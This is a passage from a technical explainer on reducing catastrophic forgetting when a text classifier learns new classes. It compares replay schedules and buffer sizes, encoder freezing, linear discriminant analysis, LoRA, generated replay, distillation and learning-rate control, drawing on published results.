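
Mixed replay has a smaller $c_1$ but a larger $c_2$ than replay afterwards. The second term grows with the disagreement between the tasks, so replay afterwards works better once the disagreement is large enough. In mixed training, the model has to fit conflicting old and new examples at the same time, which can require large changes to the weights.

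With two tasks of 24 examples each, 24 stored examples, 500 weights and no noise, replay afterwards causes less forgetting than mixed replay once $\lVert w_1^* - w_2^* \rVert^2$ exceeds about 0.45 times $\lVert w_1^* \rVert^2$. For weight vectors of equal length, this means an angle of more than about 39 degrees. If the vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, forgetting is about 0.010 with mixed replay and 0.002 with replay afterwards.

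These differences are tiny compared with the error that remains after the first task, which only reduces the model's expected squared distance from the correct weights from 1 to 0.952. A classifier that already recognises nearly all World and Sports items can forget much more than this model can.

Deng and colleagues also tested the idea on image networks. If the gradients of the least similar old task differ enough from those of the new task, their hybrid method replays that old task separately at the end. It mixes in the other old tasks as usual. Over five tasks, the method raised final accuracy from 86.2% to 87.3% on CIFAR-10, from 68.4% to 69.9% on classes from CIFAR-100, and from 61.1% to 63.3% on classes from Tiny ImageNet. With 20 tasks, the gains were 4.3 points on the CIFAR-100 classes and 3.5 points on the Tiny ImageNet classes.

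The hybrid method also adds a training phase with a learning rate 25 to 50 times lower than in the main phase. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this extra training on old images, as in the experiment by Verwimp and colleagues, rather than from separating dissimilar tasks.

Several of the theory's assumptions don't hold for the publisher. The theory assumes that the model has not already trained on the stored examples, but the anchors come from the base training set. It also assumes that both tasks have the same number of examples, while the publisher has thousands of old items and ten new ones. The networks started from random weights. They also received the task label with each image, so a final phase of training on old images could not make them confuse new classes with old ones.

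The theory measures how much the best weights for two tasks differ. World and Sports are very different subjects from Business and Science, but one output layer can classify all four, so the difference in subject does not create the conflict between weights that favours replay afterwards. The theory therefore gives the publisher little reason to abandon mixed training. If the publisher does add a final phase, that phase should include the new items.

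### Too little replay, and too much

A small amount of replay may not prevent severe forgetting. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), a language model trained repeatedly on the same solutions to reasoning problems lost 72.9 points after further training on answers alone. A small amount of replay reduced the loss to 39.6 points. A model trained on the solutions only once lost nothing in the same test, even without replay. The amount of replay a model needs may therefore depend on how it learned the old material as well as on the new data.

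*Understanding the Role of Rehearsal Scale in Continual Learning under Varying Model Capacities* (He, Bai and Yang, 2026) derives formulas for a linear model in which extra replay can make the new task harder to learn and eventually increase forgetting, but the formulas do not seem to describe replay correctly. In them, replayed examples appear to carry the new task's labels. Suppose a model has a single weight, the old task needs it to be 0 and the new task needs it to be 1, and training uses 100 examples of each. The best compromise is a weight of about 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on both tasks. The formulas instead give an error of 1 on the old task and 0 on the new one, however many old examples the model replays.

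Their network experiments are better evidence. On Tiny ImageNet, after 20 tasks, the error on the newest task was 1.01 without replay, 1.05 with a 5% buffer, 1.12 with 10% and 1.27 with 50%. On CIFAR-100, as the buffer grew from 2,000 to 10,000 images, accuracy on the newest classes fell for five of seven methods and rose for the other two. One method's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 80.2% and another's from 73.3% to 60.6%. In several tests, the error on old tasks fell at first and then rose slightly as the buffer grew.

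How much replay hurt performance on new tasks depended on which examples were in the buffer. On CIFAR-10, going from no buffer to a 50% buffer raised the error on new tasks from about 0.20 to 0.38 with random images, but only to 0.22 with images chosen by herding.

*Forget Forgetting* gives a plausible reason for the trade-off. A large buffer is almost a copy of all the old data, so it protects the old classes well but weakens the training signal for the new ones. The same trade-off appears in *Forget About It* (2025), where a language model learned mathematics and then law. Raising the share of mathematics in the second round from 1% to 10% of the input improved the mathematics score by about 1.3 points and lowered the law score by about 1.0. These input shares understate the amount of replay because the law answers were short, so mathematics made up 11% to 56% of the tokens that the model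 trained to produce.

With five anchors and five new items per class, the publisher is far from having this problem. It would arise in joint training, where thousands of old items would outnumber the ten new ones. Drawing equally from every class in each batch would prevent it, but the model would then see each new item far more often than each old one.

### When the signal is weak

Even replaying all the old data does not always prevent forgetting. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (Ding, Xu and Ji, 2026) proves this for a small two-layer network that learns a series of yes-or-no tasks. Each input has a part that carries the task's signal and a part that is only random noise. The network can get a training example right by learning the signal or by memorising the noise, but only learning the signal helps it with new examples.

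They show that a network can classify a task almost perfectly just after learning it, then fall to roughly chance after later tasks, although it trains on all the old data again each time. This can happen when the signals that support the old task are too weak compared with the noise that builds up from later tasks. After $m$ tasks, the strength of the signal that supports task $k$ is

$$\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{m} \alpha_j^3\,A_{j,k}}{(\sigma\sqrt{d}\,)^3}$$

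where $\alpha_j$ is the strength of task $j$'s signal, $A_{j,k}$ is the overlap between the signals of tasks $j$ and $k$ (1 for a task with itself), and $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ is the typical size of the noise. Suppose one task's signal is three times as strong as another's. With an overlap of 0.7, it supports the weaker task 27 × 0.7, or about 19, times as much as the weaker task's own signal does. With an overlap of 0.1, the figure is 2.7. The cube comes from the network's unusual activation function, so these numbers would not carry over to BERT.

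The formula also suggests learning tasks with strong signals first, because tasks learned early are replayed in every later round. In simulations with three tasks, this order helped the tasks with weaker signals when the overlap was 0.3 or 0.7 but made little difference at 0.1. In another test with weak signals and almost no overlap, the network learned the first task and then forgot it under full replay.

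The theory assumes a network that starts from random weights, but pretrained BERT already separates news topics well. The result is more relevant to classes that pretrained BERT separates poorly, such as the relations in FewRel. With five anchors per relation, BERT could easily learn the names in the sentences instead of the relation itself.

The advice on order is harder to apply. The tasks in this theory share the same two labels, so an overlapping signal supports the same answer in both. When a publisher adds classes, a shared signal can support competing answers. For example, the football in the share-price story counts towards Sports, although the story's label is Business.

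### Classes that overlap in meaning

The competition is strongest when two classes cover some of the same material. AG News has a "Sci/Tech" topic and Yahoo's question topics include "Computers and Internet", so a story about a new laptop chip fits both. The five-dataset BERT experiments put both labels in one list, but the model could often tell them apart by style, since AG News contains news reports and Yahoo contains users' questions. If a publisher with a Sci/Tech section adds a Computers section, the model can't use this difference in style, because all the items are news reports.

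Suppose the model can't distinguish computer stories labelled Sci/Tech from those labelled Computers. If the training set contains $a$ of the first and $b$ of the second, their total loss is

$$-a\ln p - b\ln(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the probability of Sci/Tech. The loss is lowest at $p = a/(a+b)$, so the model learns the proportions of the labels in its training data. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) makes a related general point: under ordinary fine-tuning, the data determine the best solution, so replay prevents strong forgetting only if old examples enter the training data.

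Now suppose that 40% of the old Sci/Tech items are about computers and that the new section has five labelled items:

| Old items in the second round | Computer stories labelled Sci/Tech | Computer stories labelled Computers | Probability of Sci/Tech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five anchors far from the new items | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Five random anchors, two about computers | 2 | 5 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 stored items | 400 | 5 | 0.99 |

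With either set of anchors, the model labels every computer story as Computers. Its accuracy on the old Sci/Tech test items falls to 60%, even if it classifies all the items that aren't about computers correctly. With 1,000 stored items, the model keeps the old label and hardly ever uses the new one. Because the old test labels contradict the new ones, neither joint training nor replay with any buffer size can give high accuracy on both classes. A drop in base accuracy looks like forgetting here, even though the model has learned exactly what its training data contained.

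The publisher has to decide what the labels mean before it chooses anchors. If these stories now belong in Computers, an editor should relabel the matching Sci/Tech items in both the stored data and the test set. This removes the conflict and gives the new class many more than five training examples. If both labels remain valid for these stories, the model could use a separate yes-or-no output for each class instead of softmax, where a higher probability for one class leaves less for the others.

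The trial second round that helps choose anchors can also reveal labels that need changing. An editor would read the stored Sci/Tech items that the updated model labels as Computers. If the editor agrees with the new label, the item should be relabelled. If not, the item is near the real boundary between the classes and is a good candidate for an anchor. Mask-BERT's selection rule would tend to leave out both kinds of item, which avoids contradictory labels but also loses useful anchors.

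## What works when no old examples can be stored?

Freezing most of the model is the best-tested method. In experments with the generative model Pythia-410m, it raised final accuracy on the 150 intents of CLINC150 from about 9% to 85% with no stored examples. It works less well when new classes need features that the frozen encoder lacks, and there is little evidence that it works with BERT. Other methods generate substitute examples with a model, train the new model to imitate the old one, or slow training down when it is likely to cause the most forgetting.

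### Why the old data may be missing

A bank may have to delete customers' messages after a fixed period, and a publisher may be licensed to train on agency reports but not to keep them. Terms differ even among research datasets. Kim and colleagues list FewRel under the permissive MIT License, while TACRED comes with a user agreement.

People who fine-tune another organisation's model usually don't have its original training data. Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, note that developers of mainstream open models do not disclose their instruction-tuning data. The pretraining data of most modern models is also partly or fully proprietary, according to Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*.

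Most experiments on large models measure whether the model keeps its general abilities, which is usually what someone adapting a chat model wants. The bank wants to keep its old classes, and these experiments are weak evidence about that, because a model could still solve mathematics problems while labelling every sports match report as Business.

A publisher that can't keep last year's match reports could use newly published ones as anchors instead. An editor could label five new World items and five new Sports items along with the ten novel-class items. The methods below matter when this is impossible, or when there are too many old classes to label again.

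### Freezing the encoder and the old class vectors

Zheng and colleagues designed SEQ* after finding that the encoder keeps most of what it needs while the old class vectors drift away. Without stored examples, it works like this:

1. Fine-tune the whole model briefly on the first set of classes, for three epochs with a generative model or one epoch with BERT.
2. Freeze the encoder permanently.
3. Freeze each set of class vectors once the model has learned them.
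4. In later rounds, train only the new class vectors, and score classes by cosine similarity instead of the dot product.
5. Optionally, reserve rows in the output layer for all future classes before step 1, so that these rows take part in the first round of training.

Once the encoder and the old class vectors are frozen, each old class's score on a given text stays the same. A text from an old class that was previously classified correctly can therefore be misclassified only if a new class scores higher than the correct one.

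The two-feature example shows why cosine similarity helps here. If we freeze the base class vector at (2, 2) and train only the novel one from (0, 0), each step with the dot product adds a multiple of the novel text's features to the novel vector. The base margin still falls by 0.6 for every point the novel margin gains, so enough training flips the base text's prediction.

Cosine similarity depends only on the direction of a class vector. The new class vector matches the novel text best when it points in the same direction as that text. Even then, its similarity to the base text is only 0.6, compared with 0.95 for the base class vector, so the base text keeps its label however long training continues. In practice, cosine similarity protects the old classes less, because real texts lie in a narrow cone and differ much less in direction.

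The table shows what each part contributed for Pythia-410m.

| Final accuracy without stored examples (%) | CLINC150 | FewRel |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning, dot product | 9.26 | 13.43 |
| Sequential fine-tuning, cosine similarity | 5.97 | 11.40 |
| Cosine, encoder frozen from the start | 6.08 | 7.45 |
| Cosine, old class vectors frozen | 64.28 | 33.48 |
| Cosine, both frozen, no first-round fine-tuning | 62.72 | 33.58 |
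| Cosine, both frozen after first-round fine-tuning (SEQ*) | 75.96 | 46.12 |
| SEQ* with reserved rows | 84.51 | 61.99 |
| SEQ* with reserved rows, but using the dot product | 27.20 | 17.08 |

Most of the gain came from freezing the old class vectors. Freezing only the encoder produced no gain. Fine-tuning on the first classes added about 13 points on each dataset. Reserved rows added another 9 points on CLINC150 and 16 on FewRel. Replacing cosine similarity with the dot product undid most of the improvement. The paper's appendix gives 12.26% instead of 9.26% for sequential fine-tuning on CLINC150, but this discrepancy doesn't affect these conclusions.

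The gradient account may explain why reserved rows help. A reserved row is never the correct class in the first round, so training lowers its score on every text and turns it away from the direction those texts share. When the row is later assigned to a new class, it therefore starts out giving old texts low scores. Zheng and colleagues similarly suggest that early training reduces the overlap between class vectors. They reserved exactly as many rows as they later needed. A publisher that doesn't know its future topics could reserve twenty spare rows, but how well this would work is unknown.

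SEQ* also takes little compute to train. Training on CLINC150 took 24 minutes, compared with 68 to 199 minutes for five methods that generate old examples. After the first round, each set of ten intents required training 10,240 weights instead of about 405 million.

Joint training still does better than SEQ*. Kim and colleagues report 96.3% on CLINC150 and 95.4% on FewRel for a jointly trained Pythia-410m, so SEQ* is 33 points behind on FewRel. The earlier probe results suggest that the encoder accounts for about 18 of those points, which leaves about 15 for the output layer.

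### Where freezing falls short

On the topics from AG News, DBpedia and Yahoo, SEQ* reached 70.56%, while a method that generates old examples reached 74.45%. Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap to overlapping classes, such as "Sci/Tech" and "Computers & Internet". Because the older class's vector is frozen, the model can't move it to adjust the boundary between them.

The second limit is the encoder. BERT with SEQ* scored an F1 of 28.2 on Few-NERD, a dataset with 66 detailed types of names, such as airports and hotels. The best method that kept training the encoder scored 34.7.

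The result also depends on the model. On CLINC150, SEQ* reached 87.9% with the large version of GPT-2 but 10.2% with the small one, whose training loss hardly fell with a cosine output layer.

SEQ*'s success with Pythia may not carry over to BERT. For classifying whole texts without stored examples, Zheng and colleagues tested SEQ* on BERT only in the easier setting, where the model is given the round each text came from. In the harder setting, where the model must choose among all the classes, SEQ* uses cosine similarity when there are no stored examples. When the smaller BERT was tested in that setting with one stored example per class, it reached only 13.1% on CLINC150 using cosine similarity, or 40.2% with reserved rows, compared with 69.3% using the dot product.

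BERT with SEQ* did well at labelling names within texts. Its F1 without stored examples was 67.4 on OntoNotes5 and 72.5 on a set of medical records, compared with about 5 for sequential fine-tuning. These versions could use the dot product because most words in a text belong to no name, so every round included plenty of examples of this "other" class, which the publisher's topics don't have.

The publisher also has only two base classes. Fine-tuning on World and Sports could weaken features that separate Business from Science, and a frozen encoder couldn't relearn them. The first rounds in these experiments had 5 to 11 classes, which probably prepared the encoder more broadly.

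### Keeping averages instead of examples

With a frozen encoder, the publisher could also store statistics about the old classes instead of texts. Linear discriminant analysis needs the average features $\mu_c$ of each class and one shared matrix $\Sigma$ that records how much features vary within classes. If all classes are equally common, it assigns a text to the class with the smallest distance

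$$D_c(h) = (h-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu_c)$$

Dividing by the variation makes unreliable features count for less. Suppose the Sports average is (0, 0), the Business average is (2, 2), and items within each class have standard deviations of 4 on the first feature and 0.5 on the second. In a straight line, a text at (3, 0.2) is 3.0 from Sports and 2.1 from Business, so Business is closer. But its distance $D_c$ is 0.7 from Sports and 13.0 from Business, because the first feature varies too much within each class to help much in telling them apart.

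A method called KLDA first maps the features into a space with more dimensions, where a straight boundary can separate classes that need a curved one in the original space. Kim and colleagues report that an ensemble version with Pythia-410m reaches 96.6% on CLINC150 and 94.6% on FewRel, close to joint training and far above SEQ*.

The FewRel result is hard to reconcile with the linear probe, which reached only 52% on the same model before fine-tuning. KLDA can use information that a linear probe can't, but a 42-point difference is large enough to justify repeating the experiment. Five items would also give the publisher only a rough estimate of a new topic's average.

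### Why low-rank adapters are not enough

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a popular way to fine-tune a large model cheaply. It freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the model uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 768 rows and 768 columns, it contains 589,824 weights. With a rank of 4, $B$ has four columns and $A$ has four rows, so training changes only 6,144 numbers.

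This small number might seem to protect the old classes, but Kim and colleagues found severe forgetting when they trained Llama-3.2-1B with LoRA on one task after another:

| Dataset | Final accuracy (%) | Backward transfer, trained output layer | Backward transfer, nearest class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 14.9 | −86.1 | −3.9 |
| CLINC150 | 12.0 | −89.0 | −3.8 |
| TACRED | 16.0 | −76.5 | −6.3 |

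These figures imply that the model had 83% to 95% accuracy on each task just after learning it. It then lost almost all of that accuracy at the output layer, while the features remained nearly as separable as before. Limiting how the weights can change does not replace the missing examples of old classes, and a small update can still make the model answer with the newest class names every time. The paper's results for full fine-tuning vary too much between experiments to show whether LoRA forgets less.

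Training a separate adapter for each round prevents overwriting. In Zheng and colleagues' tests with BERT, this scored 98.5% on CLINC150 and 94.0% on FewRel, but the model was given the round each text came from. AdapterCL, which uses small extra layers instead of LoRA, estimates the round by running the text through every adapter and comparing the language-modelling losses. It scored 70.4% on CLINC150 with the large GPT-2, about 17 points below SEQ*.

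### Letting the model write the old examples

A generative model can produce its own substitutes for missing examples. In LAMOL, which Sun, Ho and Lee introduced in 2019, the same model classifies texts and writes them:

1. Train the model on each task both to give the right answer and to write complete training examples, starting from a special token.
2. Before the next task, have the model write pseudo-examples of the earlier tasks, including their labels.
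3. Train on the pseudo-examples and the new examples together, again for both purposes.

The total loss is

$$L = L_{answer} + \lambda\,L_{write}$$

Zheng and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.25 and generated one pseudo-example for every five new examples. Each round of CLINC150 has 1,000 new requests, so the model generates 200 pseudo-examples. By the last round, these must cover 140 old intents, or about 1.4 per intent. With the publisher's ten new items, the same rule would produce only two pseudo-examples, so the publisher would need to set the number directly.

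Here are the results for Pythia-410m without stored examples:

| Final accuracy (%) | Topics | CLINC150 | Banking77 | FewRel | TACRED | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 19.7 | 9.3 | 14.9 | 13.4 | 12.6 | 14.0 |
| LAMOL, one shared token | 74.5 | 35.4 | 48.4 | 28.1 | 32.7 | 43.8 |
| LAMOL, one token per task | 74.1 | 43.4 | 57.0 | 28.4 | 28.8 | 46.3 |
| LAMOL with distillation | 49.9 | 42.0 | 52.6 | 25.8 | 29.0 | 39.9 |
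| SEQ* | 50.8 | 76.0 | 53.8 | 46.1 | 36.6 | 52.6 |
| SEQ* with reserved rows | 70.6 | 84.5 | 67.1 | 62.0 | 44.3 | 65.7 |

LAMOL did best on the topic data. Zheng and colleagues think that generating examples works well when the texts resemble the pretraining data, as news and encyclopedia articles do. LAMOL did much worse on the relation datasets and with many rounds. Errors may accumulate because each round trains the model partly on text that an earlier version of it generated.

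Larger models have come closer to joint training, but in an easier setting. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PPSEBM*, trained Mistral 7B on five different language tasks in turn. Their method, which uses a separate generator and a small set of weights for each task, averaged 77.4, compared with 52.6 for sequential fine-tuning, 74.1 for LAMOL and 78.2 for joint training. In a test with three tasks, its score rose from 65.8 without generated examples to 83.0 when they amounted to 5% of the new data, and to 83.4 at 20%. These experiments are task-incremental, so they provide little evidence about old and new classes competing for the same text.

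BERT is not designed to write text, so the publisher would need another model to generate World and Sports items. The publisher could then discard any item that the first-round classifier doesn't assign to the intended class. LAMOL's results suggest that news topics are a promising case for this approach. But a generator trained on private messages may have memorised some of them and could reproduce them, so generated replay doesn't automatically solve a privacy problem.

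### Replay data for large generative models

With large models, the usual purpose of generated replay is to preserve general abilities. Ding and Wang fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on medical questions and had the model recreate the kind of instructions it had originally trained on:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, so that it continues by writing a user's request. Repeat this 100,000 times.
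2. Have three models, including Llama itself and GPT-4, write three answers to each request.
3. Have the same three models score all nine answers, and keep the one with the highest average.
4. Mix the results with the medical data, which makes up 17% of the training set.

After training, the average score on four general benchmarks was 39.21, compared with 39.00 for the original model. Replaying public instruction datasets instead gave averages between 35.91 and 38.81. When Llama wrote a single answer to each request, with no scoring, the average was 38.81. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the requests, and the 900,000 candidate answers added only 0.4 points.

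The experiment does not show how much forgetting replay prevented, because it did not include a model trained on medical data alone. The learning rate was only 0.000001, so there might have been little forgetting to prevent. The 0.21-point gain came entirely from a test of instruction following, while the other three scores fell slightly.

In *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, Drayson (2026) used a similar approach to add Welsh and other skills to Nemotron 3 Super, a model with 120 billion weights. The training set had about 116,000 samples. The original model generated about 10,000 of these for replay, and another 15,000 came from Nemotron's published training data. Accuracy on a small Welsh science test rose from 54% to 72%, while accuracy on school mathematics problems stayed about the same, at 94.0% compared with 93.6%.

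This run can't separate the effect of generated replay from that of the real old data, or from that of LoRA, which Drayson used for training. Trials on a version with 4 billion weights give a rough comparison:

| Accuracy (%) | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.7 | 85.8 |
| Fine-tuned without generated replay | 86.1 | 81.7 |
| Fine-tuned with generated replay | 88.2 | 81.1 |

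Generated replay recovered most of the loss in instruction following but none of the loss in mathematics. The recovery is uncertain because a difference of 2.1 points on the 541-prompt instruction test is about one standard error if the two results are treated as independent. It is also uncertain because Drayson changed other training settings between runs.

### Learning from the earlier model's answers

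Distillation can work without old texts if the earlier model supplies target answers for the new ones. Before the second round, the publisher would save a copy of its classifier as the teacher. It would then add a penalty whenever the new model's probabilities for the old classes depart from the teacher's:

$$L = L_{cross} - \lambda \sum_{x}\;\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{old}} p_T(c \mid x)\,\ln p(c \mid x)$$

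Here $x$ runs over the new texts, $p_T$ is the teacher's probability, and $p$ is the new model's probability, rescaled so that the old-class probabilities sum to one.

Suppose the teacher scores the story about a football club's shares at 3 for Sports and 1 for World, which gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. If training lowers the scores to −1 and −3, the rescaled probabilities and the penalty stay the same. But the scores could also fall on match reports, and the model could then label those Business. This form of distillation therefore helps the model distinguish Sports from World, but not Sports from Business. Penalising changes in the scores themselves, as DER++ does on stored examples, would discourage this fall, but it wouldn't stop the Business score from rising on match reports.

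Distillation has more to work with in the name-labelling task, because the new texts contain old classes. A report labelled only for dates still mentions people, and the teacher can mark them. Zheng and colleagues compared several such methods using BERT without stored examples:

| F1 after the last round | OntoNotes5 | Medical records | Few-NERD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 4.4 | 5.3 | 3.0 |
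| ExtendNER (distillation) | 48.1 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| CPFD (distillation of features, plus the teacher's labels) | 55.6 | 43.5 | 34.7 |
| SEQ* with reserved rows | 67.4 | 72.5 | 28.2 |

Distillation prevented much of the forgetting, but freezing did better on two of the three datasets. For whole texts, adding distillation to LAMOL lowered its average from 46.3% to 39.9%, perhaps because a teacher's answers on poorly written pseudo-examples are of little use.

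### Controlling the learning rate

FINCH, the method of Prashant and colleagues, changes only the size of the training steps. It rests on a limit on how much one step can raise the loss on old tasks:

$$\Delta L_{old} \;\le\; C_1\,\eta\,\sqrt{L_{new}} + C_2\,\eta^2 L_{new}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $L_{new}$ is the loss on the current batch, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The argument has two parts. A step can change the probability of an old answer only in proportion to the learning rate and the size of the gradient. The gradient comes from the difference between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, and its size is at most a constant times the square root of the loss.

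To keep the first term of the limit constant, FINCH sets

$$\eta = \min\left(\frac{\eta_{base}}{\sqrt{\bar{L}_{new}+\varepsilon}},\; 0.00005\right)$$

where $\bar{L}_{new}$ is a moving average of the loss and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With $\eta_{base}$ at 0.00001, the learning rate is 0.000005 when the loss is 4, doubles when the loss has fallen to 1, and reaches its cap at a loss of 0.04.

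In one test, two models learned facts about 200 invented authors. The table shows the models' accuracy on questions about these authors and their average change, in points, on four general benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, new facts (%) | Qwen3-4B, general change | Llama-3-8B, new facts (%) | Llama-3-8B, general change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 53.5 | 0 | 52.8 | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 |
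| Small fixed learning rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 | 82.0 | −5.3 |
| Penalty for moving away from the old weights | 83.5 | −5.4 | 82.8 | −6.4 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | 84.3 | −1.2 |

FINCH learned the new facts as well as ordinary fine-tuning did. Its losses on the general benchmarks, summed over three kinds of new material and two models, were 3.9 points, compared with 61.9 for ordinary fine-tuning. The small fixed learning rate also reduced these losses, but mostly because the model learned less.

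There is no evidence yet that this would preserve old classes. In the two-feature example, each one-point gain in the novel margin lowers the base margin by 0.6 points at any learning rate, so smaller steps only delay the loss. Learning about invented authors doesn't create this direct competition, because the questions in the general benchmarks have different answers.

FINCH could be risky with ten new items and many epochs, because the loss soon approaches zero, which pushes the learning rate up to its cap. With plain gradient descent, the shrinking gradient would compensate, but Adam's updates stay roughly as large as the learning rate. The publisher would need to stop training early.

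### How these methods compare with stored anchors

The closest comparison uses the same five groups of classes but different models. BERT's results come from experiments that stored one example per class.

| Method | Model | What it needs | Training after the first round | Average final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | BERT | One old text per class | Whole model | 48.1 |
| DER++ | BERT | One old text per class and a teacher model | Whole model | 55.0 |
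| SEQ* with the dot product | BERT | One old text per class | New class vectors | 57.7 |
| SEQ* | Pythia-410m | No old texts | New class vectors | 52.6 |
| SEQ* with reserved rows | Pythia-410m | No old texts, but the number of future classes | New class vectors | 65.7 |
| LAMOL, one token per task | Pythia-410m | No old texts, but a model that can write them | Whole model, plus generation | 46.3 |

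Pythia-410m is larger than BERT and a different kind of model, so the 65.7% doesn't show that freezing without old data beats storing anchors. For BERT, storing even one example per class seems valuable because freezing can then use the dot product, which worked far better than cosine similarity on CLINC150. These examples take almost no space, whereas Ding and Wang's procedure requires 2.7 million scores for its candidate answers alone.

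A publisher without any old texts also cannot measure forgetting, so whichever method it uses, it needs newly labelled World and Sports items for testing. If the true accuracy on a class is 90%, a test with 100 items from that class has a standard error of 3 points. This is precise enough to detect a collapse in accuracy, but not a loss of two or three points.
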